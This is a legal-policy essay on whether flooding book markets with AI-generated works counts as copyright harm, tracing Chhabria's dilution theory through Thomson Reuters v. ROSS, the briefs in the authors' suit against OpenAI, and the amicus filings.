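*What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) argues that Chhabria was too quick to presume that flooding a market does harm. Derek Slater formerly directed information policy at Google, and Aram Sinnreich is a communication scholar and musician. They recall a fifteenth-century Venetian friar who complained that cheap printed books were driving out good authors, publishers who feared paperbacks, and film studios that feared videotape. In each case the market grew, and the owners of older works found new ways to sell them. They add that, by one estimate, musicians now release more music in a day than they did in all of 1989, while many established catalogues have risen in value.

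Several of these comparisons fit AI badly. Printing, paperbacks and videotape gave people cheaper copies of existing works, so a novelist whose hardback faced new competition could also sell the paperback rights. With language models, she has nothing similar to sell unless developers pay to train on her work. Chhabria would expect the rise in the value of music catalogues, since he thought famous works would survive, but that rise does not show how newcomers are doing.

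Synthesizers and drum machines are a closer match because they helped people make new music. Musicians' unions feared that the machines would replace players, and Slater and Sinnreich answer that the industry kept growing. But an industry can grow while players lose work to machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), in their own brief in the *Mosaic* case, cite the camera, which portrait painters feared. They write that photography led to a revival of portrait painting and let artists sell reproductions. That is a better precedent for their side, though buyers could easily tell a painting from a photograph.

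Slater and Sinnreich suggest that a flood of AI writing could make human work more valuable because it would be rarer. For that to happen, readers need to know which books people wrote, and book buyers often cannot tell. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not pass this on to customers, and none of the 14,419 novels in the sales study disclosed whether they contained any.

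Slater and Sinnreich concede that the effects of AI are hard to predict and may vary. The history they recount is a good reason for courts to demand proof of harm, as Chhabria did.

### What it would cost to require licences

The US Department of Justice makes the broadest economic case against the rule. It argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that much of the money would go to old media companies because they own so much text. It also argues that the rule would put American developers at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property, and it treats this as a threat to national security. The department does not estimate the fees, and in a footnote it takes no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible.

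Chhabria expected developers to pay and carry on training. That is a good reply to the claim that training would end, but a poor one to the claim that competition would suffer, because a company expecting billions in revenue can afford payments that a university or a start-up cannot.

Some evidence suggests that developers will pay for licenses. The Copyright Office had already listed some licensing deals, and the Justice Department acknowledges that both mainstream and independent publishers have signed agreements with AI developers. But the department says these agreements give access to live, paywalled and proprietary material, which is different from permission to train on a novel. The best-documented attempt to license books is Meta's own, which failed because individual authors held the rights. A ruling against developers would give them a much stronger reason to solve that problem,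 but nobody knows how much the solution would cost.

EFF and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, explain why smaller developers worry. One study found that at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that now exceeds 9.5 petabytes, and no one could negotiate with the owner of every page. The two groups were opposing a different proposal, that training cannot be fair use if the dataset contains unlawfully obtained copies. The dilution theory need not reach as far, because it requires substantial harm to the market for a work, and many web pages have no market to harm. But if courts must consider the effect of everyone copying books, a small developer might be held responsible for a flood of AI-generated works that larger companies mostly caused.

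The same brief lists uses of general-purpose models that have nothing to do with selling novels. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University used GPT-4 to plan and perform experiments. Journalists used OpenAI's models to build a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages of California police records. Other tools describe images for blind people. The fourth factor allows courts to weigh these real benefits, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they slightly favoured Meta. They are a strong argument against the rule only if having to pay for books would stop developers from providing them. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books also benefited readers, raising the value they got from new books in 2025, beyond what they paid, by about 7%.

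The same model can be used to search police records and to write romances, so a court cannot easily approve its training for the first purpose and not for the second. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suggest allowing general training on condition that developers block imitations of individual authors or that AI text carries a prominent label. They admit that users can get around such blocks. A block on imitating Díaz would also not help a writer whose romance competes with thousands of AI romances that imitate no specific author. Labels might help that writer more if readers care whether AI wrote a book.

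Paying authors might not reduce the flood of AI-generated books either. A licensed developer can go on producing the same AI model, and its customers can go on selling the same books. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a platform that earns more from AI content than from creators' work, and so sells as much AI content as it can without losing the creators it depends on. That result may not apply to bookselling. Even if it doesn't, licensing pays authors whose books are worth copying now, and the next Agatha Christie, whom Chhabria particularly wanted to protect, may not have published anything to license.

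## How later lawsuits have used the theory

Lawyers have used Chhabria's passage on dilution far more than judges have. In September 2026, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it filed their main fair use briefs in New York. On dilution, neither side cited any AI case newer than the two June 2025 decisions, Chhabria's in favour of the theory and Alsup's against it, although each had every reason to cite a later ruling that helped it. Later that month, a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defence in a dispute over AI training, but the product was a search tool that generated no text of its own. The New York case is a more serious test of the theory, because the authors have made dilution a main argument and OpenAI has answered it with sales data.

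### The split between the California judges

Anthropic had won on dilution before Alsup in *Bartz*, but in July 2025 it cited Chhabria's disagreement with him when it asked for permission to appeal early. A party must normally wait for a case to end before it appeals. Federal law makes an exception for a controlling legal question on which there is substantial ground for disagreement. Two judges of the same court contradicting each other within two days is good evidence of such disagreement, so Anthropic could cite the split without agreeing with Chhabria.

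The *Kadrey* plaintiffs sought an early appeal of their own in June 2026 but did not include the dilution ruling in it. Meta opposed the request, and in July Chhabria required the plaintiffs to wait.

Leaving dilution out was probably sensible. Chhabria had accepted the theory and rejected only the plaintiffs' evidence, so an appeal on that point would mostly have been about a thin record. It could also have hurt other authors if the appeals court had rejected the theory itself. As a result, another case may well give an appeals court its first chance to consider Chhabria's reasoning.

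Two suits in the same district raise related questions. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics, and the court has set hearings for 21 and 30 October 2026. Lyrics are short, and a publisher that can show a model repeating them has a claim of direct substitution, so a judge could rule for the publishers without mentioning dilution. *In re Mosaic LLM* is closer to *Kadrey* because it concerns books, and the court has moved its hearing to 18 December 2026. The judges in these cases can follow Chhabria, Alsup or neither, because one district judge's decision does not bind another.

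### The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* began before ChatGPT existed. ROSS was building a search engine that lawyers could question in plain language, and a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors place above each opinion. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use.

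The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, agreed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In her summary, the use was not fair because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched to ROSS.

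Those reasons do not depend on dilution, although the AI Coalition for Data Integrity had urged the court to recognise dilution as one of several harms. The court had to consider only competition from one rival service.

Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report written before the appeal was argued, named the main differences between Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS's tool was not generative, Westlaw's headnotes were relatively uncreative, and the two products competed more directly. The difference in creativity should help novelists, because novels get stronger protection than legal summaries. The other two differences make the case a poor guide to dilution. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* recounts that ROSS even conceded at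 the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user, which the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to say about its product and a novel.

The case does help authors in one respect, because ROSS lost even though its customers never saw a headnote. Its tool returned only passages from uncopyrighted judicial opinions. Critics of dilution say that competition should count only if the copier's product gives people the owner's protected expression. On the strictest version of that view, ROSS should have had a good defence. A generative AI company can answer that ROSS copied the headnotes to enter their owner's business, whereas people also use language models to edit emails and write code. That answer is strong for Llama as Chhabria described it, but weaker for a company that set out to replace authors, as the New York plaintiffs say OpenAI did.

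In April 2026, the same appeals court had declined to presume market harm in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. It found that a website that republished building standards word for word was probably making fair use of them. Sterne Kessler notes that the standards' owner had failed to prove that the site was taking over its market. ROSS relied heavily on that decision. It also pointed the court to the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI case, but Thomson Reuters said the statement did not support ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

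Both camps have treated the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS as important. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, gives its view in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The court said that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Courts in California and New York do not have to follow the ruling.

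### What the authors argue against OpenAI

The New York litigation combines suits that news organisations, publishers and authors brought in several federal districts. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the novelists George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, and the Authors Guild. Judge Sidney Stein had not certified the proposed class of book owners by 20 November, according to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The book plaintiffs and OpenAI have each asked him for summary judgment.

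Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), which covers 194 books, adopts almost all of Chhabria's reasoning. It quotes his example of a reader who buys a machine-written romance novel and his line that indirect substitution is still substitution. It dismisses Alsup's view as too narrow, arguing that language models can produce unlimited text at very little cost and "are not children learning how to read and write".

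The authors suing OpenAI disagree with Chhabria about proof. They argue that OpenAI must show that its use does no harm, and that they need not offer "empirical data" of their own because courts often infer market harm through logic. They cite the Internet Archive decision on free digital lending, which Chhabria refused to extend to dilution. That decision came from the Second Circuit, so it binds Judge Stein in New York but not Chhabria, who sits in the Ninth. Stein could still read it as narrowly as Chhabria did, and Chhabria's reason, that dilution requires many more assumptions, applies equally well in New York.

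The authors have some evidence. They say it is undisputed that AI books now compete at the highest levels of sales, which fits what Chakrabarty and colleagues found among self-published novels. Much of the rest, including the share of new books that AI produces, is redacted in the public version of their brief.

The authors suing OpenAI also argue dilution under the first fair-use factor, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs did not do. Chhabria had found no sign that Meta built Llama so that people could write books to compete with the plaintiffs'. In a footnote, he suggested that the first factor might be decided differently for a model designed to create works "that competed with the originals without being substantially similar". The authors say OpenAI built such a model. They say its head of writing quality repeatedly affirmed that he wanted the models to substitute for authors, and that Jack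 Clark, then its policy director, acknowledged the threat in May 2020.

The claim that OpenAI meant to displace authors may be the plaintiffs' most important addition to the theory. If Judge Stein accepts that claim, the first fair use factor will help OpenAI less than it helped Meta, and the plaintiffs could succeed with weaker proof of lost sales.

The strength of the evidence of intent depends partly on documents the public cannot see. One public remark, by an early OpenAI employee, is less damning than the authors need. A brief from entertainment-industry labour unions quotes him as predicting that better models would make "genre fiction authors" more worried about being replaced on Amazon. This shows that someone at the company foresaw dilution, but not that the company trained its models to cause it. A product that more than a billion people use for all sorts of tasks obviously has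 other purposes.

Another of the authors' arguments is hard to reconcile with dilution. To show that OpenAI had no good reason to copy their books, they say it admits it could have built a functional model without them. But if the books hardly mattered, a model built without them might flood the market just as badly, and Chhabria would not attribute that harm to the copying. The authors can answer this by distinguishing general abilities from good writing. A model may not need *A Game of Thrones* to recommend a park or write computer code, but it may need novels to write fiction that sells. They do argue that OpenAI wanted books for their expressive qualities. For dilution to work, they will have to show that those qualities made a real difference to the AI-generated books people now sell.

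### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI (2026) first argues that dilution does not count, whatever the evidence. It calls Chhabria's discussion of dilution dicta and "wrong under Second Circuit law" and quotes the treatise *Patry on Copyright*, which calls the theory "nuts". Much of its argument follows other critics' objections about what counts as a substitute.

This argument has more force in New York than it had before Chhabria, because two Second Circuit decisions bind Stein: Google Books and *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014). In *HathiTrust*, the court approved a searchable index that libraries had made from scanned books. OpenAI quotes the court's statement that economic harm from transformative uses "does not count". Read literally, that would defeat the dilution theory if Stein found training transformative, as both Chhabria and Alsup did. The literal reading is probably too broad, because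 a year later, in Google Books, the same court found Google's index transformative and still asked whether authors' lost sales amounted to a "meaningful or significant effect". Even so, the *HathiTrust* statement gives the authors another reason to contest the first factor vigorously.

Dilution matters in this case partly because there is little evidence of direct substitution. OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, usually a few dozen words. It also says the plaintiffs' expert needed more than 5.3 million attempts to extract three passages longer than 300 words. All three came from Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, and the longest was 1,899 words, about 0.6% of the book.

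OpenAI relies on the economist Gregory Leonard for evidence on lost sales. He found no systematic decline in the sales trend of the plaintiffs' books after OpenAI launched its products, and no statistically significant effect on the prices of the books he tested. He also compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of books OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference. OpenAI says the plaintiffs criticised this work but produced no empirical analysis of their own.

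The comparison with other books is a weak test of dilution, although it seems the most rigorous of these tests. If AI novels flood the market, they compete with every human novel in the same genre, including those that no developer copied. Sales of copied and uncopied books would fall together, and Leonard would find no difference between them. His method is much better at detecting direct substitution, in which a model's output replaces the particular books the model was trained on.

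The sales trend is better evidence for OpenAI, since dilution should eventually affect sales. But like Meta's evidence in *Kadrey*, it covers past sales by mostly well-known writers. Leonard also excluded some of the 194 books from his comparison because they had not sold enough, yet under Chhabria's theory, books with modest sales should be among those hurt most. His results still make it hard for these plaintiffs to claim that they have already lost much money.

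Timing and attribution also create problems for the authors. The suit covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and anyone writing a book with AI today can choose newer ones. The authors answer that courts must ask what would happen if OpenAI's conduct became widespread. OpenAI replies that if its own use did no significant harm, similar uses by others would do none either. That does not follow if the harm is cumulative, as Chhabria's theory supposes.

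The authors do not need to settle all this now for the theory to survive. They have asked Stein to rule for them without a trial, which looks difficult on dilution because they acknowledge that "the parties dispute many facts regarding substitution". But if he accepts the legal theory and finds enough evidence for a jury to weigh, the same dispute could defeat OpenAI's motion.

The news organisations might eventually make better plaintiffs than the novelists, since Chhabria put news articles among the works most exposed to AI competition. But readers mostly want an article's information, which copyright does not protect, so OpenAI could rely even more directly on the Google Books decision.

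### The amicus briefs in New York

Outside groups have filed 56 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation, according to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that opposes restrictions on training. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution, and only the market for training licences drew more comment. Kang, who works for the Authors Alliance, thinks 56 briefs is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. The Authors Alliance filed one of the briefs against dilution.

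The totals measure interest more than legal merit, but some briefs show how positions have developed. In *Concord*, the Association of American Publishers and its allies did not list dilution among the harms they described. In New York, the association warns that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to "the flood of AI-generated books". The difference may reflect the subject of each case, since *Concord* is about lyrics, but it suggests that publishers now see dilution as worth arguing in a case about books.

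The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that favours stronger competition policy, supports the news plaintiffs with a different argument, that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. This helps counter the charge that authors want protection from rivals, because it treats the free use of their work as the unfair advantage. It does not settle whether the fourth factor covers losses from competition with books or articles that copy nothing.

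The Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made for AI would spread beyond AI. That worry has some basis, since section 107 does not mention the technology a copier uses. However, Chhabria's reasoning depends on copying that helps produce enormous numbers of competing works, and few other activities involve such copying.

Stein could also rule for the authors without deciding whether dilution counts, if he found training non-transformative and counted lost licensing fees as market harm. The authors say that AI companies have signed more than 120 publicly disclosed licences with content providers, and that developers have spent well over $1 billion on books for training, including payments for past use. Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees, but the authors rely on a 1994 Second Circuit decision that did count them when a company photocopied journal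 articles. Copyright Alliance (2026), in its brief for the plaintiffs, also focuses its argument about market harm on licensing. OpenAI answers with a later Second Circuit decision that rejected such fees for transformative uses.
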